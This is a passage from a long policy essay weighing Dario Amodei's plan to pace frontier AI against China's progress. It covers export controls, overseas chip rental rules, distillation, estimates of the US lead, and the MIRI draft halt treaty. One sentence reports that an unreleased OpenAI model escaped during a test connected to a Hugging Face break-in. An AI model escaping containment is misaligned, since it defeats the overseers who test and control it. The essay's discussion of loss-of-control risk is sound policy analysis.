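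This concern limits how far Amodei would slow down. He writes that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", a passage that Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, quotes and criticises. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Chinese ones would pull ahead.

Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead would last L/(1 − s) months. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and researches global risks, puts the lead at about six and a half months. It would last about 13 months if the Americans slowed to half speed and about 26 if they slowed to three-quarter speed. In both cases, they would have given up about six and a half months of progress by the time Chinese developers caught up.

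Amodei wants to gain a year or two, roughly two to four times the current lead over China. Either Chinese developers must slow down too, as ChinaTalk expects if they have fewer American advances to follow, or the lead must grow. Amodei's plan relies mainly on widening the lead by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, and protecting American models against theft and distillation. He thinks widening the lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate limits.

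In its May paper, Anthropic sets a target of a 12-to-24-month American lead over China by 2028. If the United States closes the gaps in its controls, the paper projects that China will not have models like the best American ones of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. If the gaps stay open, it projects that China will remain a few months behind or catch up. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, which it expects to go best when the American lead is large.

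A lead of 12 to 24 months would be just enough for the slowdown that Amodei wants, if the United States used all of it. But in the paper's favourable scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028, which would be hard while slowing down. Amodei also wants three to five years to widen the lead, though he expects a dangerous swarm within a year. Evaluators and common standards could start right away, but for now any large slowdown would have to fit within a lead of months.

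In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, host embedded evaluators, obey speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the development of new capabilities. Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

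The sequel also calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone, including China. Amodei has not answered. Chinese participation would address only the first reason, so he might well oppose a total pause even if China signed. Including China therefore matters more to how long he would slow down than to whether he would stop.

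### Supporters, opponents and Anthropic's interest

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's call, Musk by replying "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman backed pacing and the evaluators, while Musk named no policy. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert supported pacing over a pause but argued that nobody can really measure the frontier. This would make it hard to tell when a slowdown had used up the lead.

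Like Trump, his former AI adviser David Sacks rejected the slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing dismissed Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Washington has accepted part of the plan's first step, however. Amodei says the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies advocates measures similar to Anthropic's evaluators.

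Anthropic would benefit commercially from much of this. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company is winning the race it wants to slow. It has had two consecutive profitable quarters, has told investors of a possible $30 trillion market and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit would make it harder for competitors to overtake Anthropic. Chip controls and measures against distillation would also weaken the Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. Karpf concludes that Amodei and other company heads shouldn't set the pace.

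Anthropic has also accepted costs. In September 2025 it barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its models, according to Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf. Chhabra said no other frontier company had done so.

The opponents of controls have financial interests too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has argued for selling more chips to China, would profit from the sales. 80,000 Hours, citing The New York Times, reports that Sacks pushed to loosen export restrictions on Nvidia while holding stakes in 449 AI-related companies. Sacks says ethics officials approved this. These interests don't show whether controls work, which depends on what the controls cover and how Chinese companies have responded.

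### What the United States restricts

American controls cover AI chips, the machines that make them and the fast memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the US and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and banned sales of the memory in December 2024. Memory is still a problem for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

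In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption that officials would deny export licences for certain chips bound for China, and had them judge each application individually instead. This made it possible for Nvidia to sell China the H200, one of its top chips, but Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. According to the Asia Society, later remarks by US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that China had bought none. A government whose overriding aim was to reach the frontier first would probably have let its companies buy the chips.

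Renting chips was a larger gap in the controls. The law covered the sale of chips but not remote use, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on banned Nvidia chips in another country. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia to do this on about 300 rented servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

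The Commerce Department acted in November instead, after a scandal over Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Under the new rule, suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million in "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100s or H200s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), linked data centres that share computing work count as one, and chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts using them to serve such a customer.

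The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and files reports. It took effect on 19 November. Operators who already serve Chinese companies generally have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that it is unclear which existing contracts qualify for the delay. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule for the Commerce Department. According to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

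DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3. On 750 comparable chips, that would take a little over five months. Under the rule, Chinese companies can therefore rent enough chips to train a model like V3 without a licence, but not to train a much larger one in a reasonable time. A company could perhaps rent chips from several unconnected data centres, but it could not easily combine them for one training run without making the data centres "linked".

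### How much compute China has

Shortly before the November rule, 80,000 Hours estimated that the United States had roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. It also reported that the United States produces about 50 times as much. The gap in use is smaller than the gap in production because China gets so many American chips. These chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027, and renting is the largest source. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

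Other estimates of the ratio are lower. Anthropic's May paper cites a study that put it at about 11 if the United States tightened its controls, and an earlier essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put it at 10. Both figures imply a large American advantage, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

Each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a compute ratio of 16 doesn't put China 16 times as far behind. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that a difference this large would by itself put China about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about three and a quarter months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, which cuts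 the lag by six and a half months and leaves the roughly six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports. These figures are consistent, but they may come from the same model, so their agreement does not confirm them.

The same rule gives a rough idea of what the controls could achieve:

| China's computing power | US advantage | Lag with distillation | Lag without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
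| As estimated before the November rule | 16 times | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Without rented chips (a quarter less) | 21 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| Without any American chips (two-thirds less) | 48 times | 12 months | 18 months |

Ending rental would lengthen China's lag by little more than a month, while ending distillation would add more than six. Doing both would produce a lead of about 14 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's target. The last row isn't achievable, because controls can't remove the American chips already in China. The table probably understates the effect on the largest models, since companies rent advanced chips partly for big training runs, and a chip shortage disrupts one large run more than many small jobs.

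### Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in autumn 2026

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the model would have about 3 trillion parameters, and that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. The new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The rule came into force only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why the company was already behind.

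Moonshot may have more to lose from the rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. One person who knew its operations said Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it lost all overseas access, because Chinese data centres could not replace the lost computing power. Kimi K4 might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

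A delay of six months or more is much longer than the roughly one month the table gives for ending rental. The two estimates are compatible because the table spreads the loss over the whole Chinese industry, and Moonshot depends on overseas chips more than most developers. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that Alibaba is in a similar position, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. China's overall lag depends on its best developer, so companies with more domestic chips could reduce the effect by overtaking Moonshot.

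The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) names DeepSeek and Z.ai as companies whose flagship models are stalling. The more specific reports about DeepSeek concern distillation. Tom's Hardware cites The Information's report that DeepSeek was struggling with American companies' defences against distillation, and adds that DeepSeek was moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. The evidence that chip controls have delayed DeepSeek is therefore weaker than the evidence for the other two companies.

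Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says the two causes affect different stages of training. Answers from American models help most in post-training, which companies repeat for each intermediate release, so blocking distillation has a quick effect. Overseas chips matter most for the large pretraining runs behind a new flagship model. If Chan is right, the reports from autumn 2026 mostly reflect distillation defences, and the effect of the November rule will appear during 2027.

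The reports call for some caution because the people who described the delays were anonymous, and Chinese developers could gain from persuading Washington that the controls hurt them, or from having an excuse for a late model. But the reports fit what Amodei had told ChinaTalk after DeepSeek became famous, which was that DeepSeek's ability to keep making near-frontier models would depend on how many chips it could get.

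### Efficiency and domestic chips

Alvin Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, argues that the controls are defeating their own purpose. Graylin says the gap between Chinese and American models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while Washington was tightening the controls. Scarcity pushed companies such as DeepSeek to do more with fewer chips and Chinese chipmakers to develop alternatives to Nvidia's. Tencent and Alibaba executives have told investors that Chinese developers will increasingly need domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, and some observers think the shift will be hard to reverse.

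Graylin's estimate of two or three months is shorter than most measurements from 2026, which fall between four and eight, but the gap has shrunk since its peak in 2024. The narrowing doesn't show that the controls failed, because Chinese companies were getting round them. Besides renting, they bought more than a million gaming and design graphics cards this year that fell just under the limits. US prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with advanced chips to China. Better enforcement has had a visible effect. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits for chip exports, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

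Chinese developers have become more efficient. In late November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 or 3 trillion. If that is accurate, better design can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic argues that better methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. American companies can also adopt the methods that Chinese developers publish. Efficiency therefore helps China most when its developers find methods that American companies have missed or cannot quickly copy.

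The argument about domestic chips is stronger in the longer term. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei's total computing output would be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, falling because Nvidia's output is growing faster. Triolo nevertheless calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can handle long training runs at close to Western performance.

Selling more chips to China would also probably not make it less determined to build its own. Beijing launched its main chip programmes before the controls began, and it discouraged purchases of the H200 after Washington allowed them. The controls have probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway. They look useful for gaining a year or two in the late 2020s, as Amodei's plan requires, but they would be a poor basis for limits meant to last for decades.

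### Whether any lead would be enough

Qian thinks a larger lead would not make Americans willing to slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that the United States needed stricter controls to feel comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough. The policies imply that a larger lead is always better. Amodei similarly writes that a key part of pacing is to keep the lead "as large as possible".

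Qian blames this on what the article calls the "but China" bundle, six areas in which Americans believe China is catching up or winning. Three are inputs to AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (sales, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy). Each gives Americans a reason to feel insecure even when Chinese models are months behind.

Qian argues that China's advantages are weaker than they look or matter little to frontier progress. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two-thirds of it, and power is of little use without advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, and developers in both countries train on much the same material, most of it Western.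 The newer gains come from post-training, for which Chinese companies still buy specialised data.

The argument explains why Washington keeps worrying about China despite the measured gap. It doesn't show that the worry is always mistaken, because a company can have better models than those it has published, and a gap of some months could close if the leader paused. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months at least specifies how large a lead to build. But neither the target nor Amodei's plan specifies how large the lead must be before the United States should start using it to slow down. A government could therefore accept every step of the plan and keep postponing the slowdown.

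According to thezvi's summary, Amodei partly answers this in his sequel by arguing that the United States already has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip controls. thezvi goes further and thinks the lead is already large enough to make the risk of China pulling far ahead manageable. Congress could test Qian's claim by passing a law that requires a slowdown once an agreed measure of the gap reaches a set size.

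### Controls as containment and as leverage

Other critics think the plan would make China less likely to sign an agreement. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, writes that it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. Falcucci accepts that chip controls may be sound but would lead with what both countries stand to lose, as the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear weapons did. Falcucci also cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively made the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. Falcucci admits that the study measured public opinion, not the views of leaders, so it is better evidence about support for a deal in the United States than about Beijing's response.

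In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If the game-theory model by Roussel and colleagues is right, a larger American lead would make a Chinese race less dangerous without making China more willing to stop.

Controls can also raise China's cost of racing, which in Gan's model makes a pause agreement more attractive to it. This is the best theoretical support for the reply that controls provide leverage. Anthropic makes the same reply in political terms, expecting a commanding lead to give the United States "significant leverage" with Beijing on AI governance and trade. A lead at least provides more time if the talks fail.

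Graylin warns that this leverage will shrink because China will have less reason to make concessions for access to American chips and software as it replaces them. On that view, Washington should use its leverage soon, whereas Amodei would build a larger lead before negotiating serious limits.

Leverage also depends on Washington being willing to give something up. If China accepted verified limits on its largest training runs, the United States could offer more chips or legal access to overseas data centres in return. But Amodei's phrase "holding the line on export controls" suggests keeping the controls in place during the talks. If Beijing expects the controls to continue whatever it does, they give it little reason to sign. An offer of chips might not tempt Beijing much either, since it told its own companies not to buy the H200.

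## What Chinese developers would do if American ones slowed alone

Amodei's limit on how far American companies can slow down assumes that Chinese developers would continue at their usual speed. Several writers disputed this in 2026, arguing that Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones, so an American slowdown would slow China too and could begin without an agreement.

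The essay *America First* (August 2026) argues that two claims made by opponents of a slowdown are in tension. Opponents often say that China would overtake the United States, and some of them also say that Chinese developers owe their progress to copying American models. A developer that depends on copying may be racing to keep up, but it might not be able to take the lead if the models it copies improved more slowly. American rules alone might then slow AI everywhere, much sooner than a treaty could. The essay expresses doubt that global negotiations would work, citing the dysfunction of the World Trade Organization, and predicts that a treaty with China alone would bring its own problems.

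The evidence for this is thin. The argument relies on a few social media posts, one of them a rough estimate by the independent researcher Gavin Leech of what contributed to Kimi K3. The author admits that it is speculation and not "particularly empirically grounded", and would like to see a measure of how much of each foreign model comes from the public abilities of American ones.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reached a similar view that month. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. The project's own plan, *AI 2040*, also put international coordination before serious domestic rules. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that it may be better to start in the US and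 widen the effort later. It argues that a domestic slowdown would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

### How much China owes to American progress

In December ChinaTalk estimated that China was about six to seven months behind the United States and would be about 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the American lead. It calls following "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another.

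The smaller figure is the measured gap between public models. ChinaTalk estimates that the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies wait longer than Chinese ones to release their best models.

The larger figure adds the effect of distillation. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks distillation removes about 6.5 months, or half, of the 13-month lead that America's 16-fold advantage in compute would otherwise bring. The institute's evidence includes experiments in which smaller models learned from DeepSeek's R1.

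Experiments give only a rough idea of how much compute distillation saves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines smaller Qwen models trained on R1's answers. Distillation gave a severalfold compute saving over ordinary pretraining on graduate-level science questions, and a saving of hundreds of times or more on a mathematics benchmark. Savings that vary so much between two tests are weak evidence about general ability. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller without closing it. The institute's estimate that distillation is worth four times as many chips is in the same range.

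The sources disagree more about the other ways of following. ChinaTalk thinks they push the total above 6.5 months. A company that waits a few months can pay much less than the leading companies did for datasets and training exercises. It can also read about or steal techniques that others have already proved. Epoch AI is more sceptical about copying ideas, because American companies can copy Chinese ideas too, especially published ones. Even a company that understood a new American model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and by then the leader would have moved on. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly do if they could copy the results.

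Others think Chinese progress depends less on following American developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in written testimony in April that distillation "can only improve models to a limited extent" and that Chinese companies were making genuine innovations. Graham Webster of Stanford University argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that distillation is only one reason for the quality of Chinese models. Moonshot attributed Kimi K3's gains to changes in its design and denied that they came from distillation, VOA reported.

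By contrast, an older Astral Codex Ten estimate put the value of a tenfold compute advantage at one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth roughly 14 to 29 months, and following American developers would be helping China even more than the institute thinks.

Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. This matches the institute's figure, but Khan has also written for the institute, so the estimates may not be independent.

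The scale of distillation is better documented than its effect. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from research into industry, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Much of this activity produces small, cheap models for uses such as manufacturing, so it is weaker evidence of how Chinese developers reach the frontier.

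ByteDance's attempt to do without distillation provides some evidence of the effect. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would no longer distil other companies' models, and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. A company has little reason to admit this unless it is true, but ByteDance is only one company, and its rivals may have pulled ahead for other reasons too.

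If American models improved more slowly, the benefits China gets from the United States would shrink only where they depend on new American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and those derived from the United States. It counts gains from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training exercises, espionage and researchers' use of American models as derived. Smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, and they would run just as fast during an American slowdown.

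### The gap after a year

What matters for an American slowdown is how fast each country would move. A simple formula relates the two speeds to the gap:

new gap = old gap + months × (US speed − Chinese speed)

A speed of 1 is the normal pace of progress, and the formula counts the gap in months of progress at that pace. As an illustration, suppose the gap is 6.5 months and American developers work at half speed for a year. The result depends on what Chinese developers do:

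| Chinese speed | New gap, in months of normal progress | Time since American models had the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 1 month |
| Three-quarters | 3.5 | 7 months |
| Half | 6.5 | 12.5 months |

The last column shows the gap as researchers usually report it. A leader at half speed takes twice as long to cover the same distance, which makes the reported gap longer. In the middle row, Chinese developers have closed nearly half the distance, yet the reported gap has grown slightly, from 6.5 months to 7. A government that relied on the usual measurements during a slowdown could lose much of its lead before it noticed.

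Whether Chinese developers would take the lead depends on the starting gap as well as each side's speed. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. If American developers worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept full speed, China would end the year two months ahead if the actual gap is four months, but still three months behind if it is nine.

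The estimates of dependence give some idea of which row is most likely. If Chinese developers lost every benefit of following as soon as the Americans slowed, but their own chips and research kept improving at the normal pace, they would progress as if they had started 13 months behind. They would be about seven months behind after a year, close to the bottom row, and would catch up after 26 months. If they kept every benefit of following, they would catch up after 13 months. On the institute's figures, an American slowdown to half speed could therefore last roughly one to two years before China caught up, which is about as long as Amodei wants.

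If ChinaTalk is right that following is worth more than 6.5 months, the upper figure should be longer. The calculation assumes that Chinese research would not slow down with fewer American discoveries to build on, and that AI will not start to speed it up. Correcting these two assumptions would change the figure in opposite directions.

### Limits on inputs and methods

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown that it thinks could be politically possible and effective. It draws on work by the AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research institute Forethought on how the United States could pace its developers. According to ChinaTalk, nobody had combined that work with the estimates of distillation to ask what would then happen to Chinese AI.

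The first kind restricts what companies use or how they work, for instance by limiting their compute or stopping them from using AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead this way but stay ahead. One reason is that capability rises much more slowly than compute, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect.

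By the institute's figures, each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months. As a rough estimate, if American companies gave up half their compute, their lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about 3.25, and if they gave up three-quarters, it would disappear. The second result is probably too pessimistic, since a follower gains little by distilling a model that is no better than its own. Still, cutting compute by much more than half would use up most of the lead unless chip controls also reduced China's share. Some of the chips that American companies stopped using might also reach the rental market, where Chinese companies could try to get them.

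The Institute for Progress, whose estimate supports much of this case, is more cautious about a slowdown. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides". They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and only after that point encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest research. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China and to develop ways of verifying an agreement. Lifland and colleagues, by contrast, start from the risk of human extinction and want rules ready to slow all frontier AI development.

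A rule against automating research could also keep the United States from widening its lead. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, companies with more compute will be able to run more automated researchers and so move further ahead, even if the ratio of compute between companies stays the same. The United States would give up its largest potential advantage, but also the one that Amodei and others consider most dangerous.

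### Delayed releases

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies develop models at their usual speed but test each one for longer before releasing it. ChinaTalk assumes that following American releases speeds China up by about six months, and that American companies delay those releases by an extra six. Chinese developers would then be learning from material about six months older, so the balance between the two countries might hardly change. ChinaTalk thinks the gap might even grow if unreleased models are counted.

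Without that effect, the delay would look risky. Public American models would not improve for six months, and a Chinese industry at full speed would come within half a month of them. The argument holds only if Chinese developers lose nearly all the benefit of following. ChinaTalk's figures are barely consistent with this, and a developer with good models of its own would not lose that benefit all at once.

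ChinaTalk points out that delayed release "isn't pacing", because capabilities would grow as fast as before inside the companies. A delay would help against misuse and could give defenders time to repair software before a model that can attack it goes on sale, but it would do much less against loss of control. OpenAI had not released the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so a rule on releases would not have kept that model out of the test in which it escaped.

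*America First* conflates slowing releases with slowing development. It describes a scenario in which American companies release new capabilities more slowly while continuing their internal work, which would preserve their lead. That might slow China, but it would not give safety researchers more time before the next dangerous model existed.

### How the link could weaken

American companies are trying to stop distillation, and success would change how Chinese developers respond to an American slowdown. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover a model's hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in less than 1%. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive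 to distil.

If the defences against distillation held, China would fall further behind, but a later American slowdown would then affect it less. The same 6.5 months would appear either as extra lead, if American companies ended distillation first, or as a drag on China, if it were still distilling when they slowed down. On the institute's figures, an American industry at half speed would stay ahead for about 26 months either way, so expecting a distillation crackdown to allow a longer slowdown probably counts the benefit twice.

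Distillation is hardest to block in computer programming. Companies can hide a model's reasoning, but when a customer uses a model to write software, its edits and tests usually run on the customer's own machine. ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese developer can therefore record what the model did, check whether the code works and train on the successes. It thinks programming is where China has gained most from following the United States and where the gap between them is smallest. It also thinks programming may be the most worrying ability, because it helps models build their successors and break into computers. The American lead may therefore be shorter in programming, where it may matter most, than it is overall.

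Chinese research may also come to depend less on American work. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, someone familiar with DeepSeek said the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower". These examples show how much Chinese developers have relied on Americans to choose the direction, but Chinese developers would keep what they have learned if Americans slowed. Zhang banned distillation at ByteDance for a similar reason. According to a Chinese report of his remarks, copying Claude could narrow the gap but could hardly put ByteDance ahead. The Information reported a less strategic motive for the ban, to avoid angering the White House.

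Chinese companies would need time to become independent of American models. American companies now use more than half their computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A company that distills an American model, by training its own model on the outputs, gets some of the results without running the trials. If better American models came out more slowly, Chinese companies would have to run more trials themselves, and they are short of chips.

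China could, however, pool its chips in one project. The AI Futures Project's earlier article *Why America Wins* points out that a country's AI ability depends on how much compute it puts into a single project. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI compute when the group wrote the article. By the institute's rule, a state project with four times the compute of the best-equipped Chinese company would gain about 6.5 months, the whole measured gap. Beijing has had little reason to force its companies to combine while they were close behind a fast-moving leader. It might have more if the leader slowed down and China could take first place.

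Theft would completely break the link between American and Chinese progress. Lifland and colleagues are right that slower American research would leave less to steal, but this applies to limits on inputs and methods, not to delayed releases. If companies delayed releases, they would hold models much better than anything on sale, and for longer. A thief who took one model's weights would gain the months of progress that the delay was meant to deny China.

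Chinese secrecy would make all these effects harder to see. ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush out their best models, so public tests probably show most of what they can do. That could change as the models become more dangerous. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026) considers what Beijing will do once a Chinese company matches Anthropic's Mythos, and whether it will "license, lock down, or let it rip". If Beijing locked such models down, Washington could no longer estimate the Chinese speed in the formula from public scores. American rules that assumed a lead of several months might then rely on a badly outdated figure.

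Chinese companies could exceed full speed, or a speed of 1, if they automated more of their research while American ones held back. At 1.25, with American companies at half speed, they would be two and a half months ahead after a year. Some Chinese researchers doubt they could speed up this way, since automated research may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies accustomed to distillation have not built.

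### Dangerous abilities that arrive later

Chinese models would continue to improve even if the United States kept its lead. 80,000 Hours suggests that people should expect whatever worries them about today's best American AI to appear in Chinese AI about six months later. Given the 6.5-month gap, Chinese developers would match today's best American models in 6.5 months at full speed, almost nine months at three-quarter speed, and 13 months at half speed. An American slowdown could at best delay when China develops abilities that American companies already have.

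For abilities that nobody has yet, a slowdown could do more. Suppose American companies would normally reach some dangerous ability in a year, and Chinese companies 6.5 months later. At half speed, the Americans would take two years. If Chinese developers also slowed to half speed, they would take just over three years, and the world would have gained time to prepare. At three-quarter speed, they would reach the ability within weeks of the Americans. At full speed, they would reach it after 18.5 months, before the Americans, and the slowdown would have delayed only the American model.

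An American lead gives little protection against misuse once a dangerous model can be downloaded. Webster argues in Transpacifica that no worldwide solution can be complete without both the United States and China. That claim is hard to dispute for misuse, because American restraint alone can delay the release of such a model but not prevent it.

The technical evidence gives little support to the claim that an agreement cannot start without China. On the usual estimate of the gap, American companies could work at half speed for about a year before Chinese ones caught up, even if the Chinese companies did not slow at all. Representative Guthrie's objection may still hold politically, because Congress could refuse to act for as long as it believed that every month counted. Chinese developers would also slow somewhat without signing anything, because they depend partly on American models. That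 effect would weaken as they learned to do without those models, and no treaty could oblige them to stay dependent.

The claim that an agreement could not last without China still holds. The estimates suggest that a substantial slowdown limited to the United States could last one to two years, or less if the starting gap is closer to four months than seven. Washington would need to have China's agreement by then or be ready to speed up again.

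## A treaty led by the United States and China: the MIRI draft

An American slowdown of a year or two would help only if that were long enough to learn how to control advanced AI. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, think this could take decades. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would jointly lead a halt to development until that work is done. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers call its numbers best guesses and admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it.

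Governments could support the treaty without sharing MIRI's pessimism. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. Scher and colleagues argue that a risk of this size would be enough to justify a halt, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

### Why neither country could do it alone

If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. Either way, the halt would end with a less cautious developer at the frontier. A halt by China alone would not work either, because the strongest models are American.

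Chinese developers might take some months longer if they had less American work to follow. Those months matter a lot to Amodei, who hopes to gain a year or two, but hardly at all to someone who wants decades of delay. The case for having China as a founding party therefore depends mostly on how long safety research would take.

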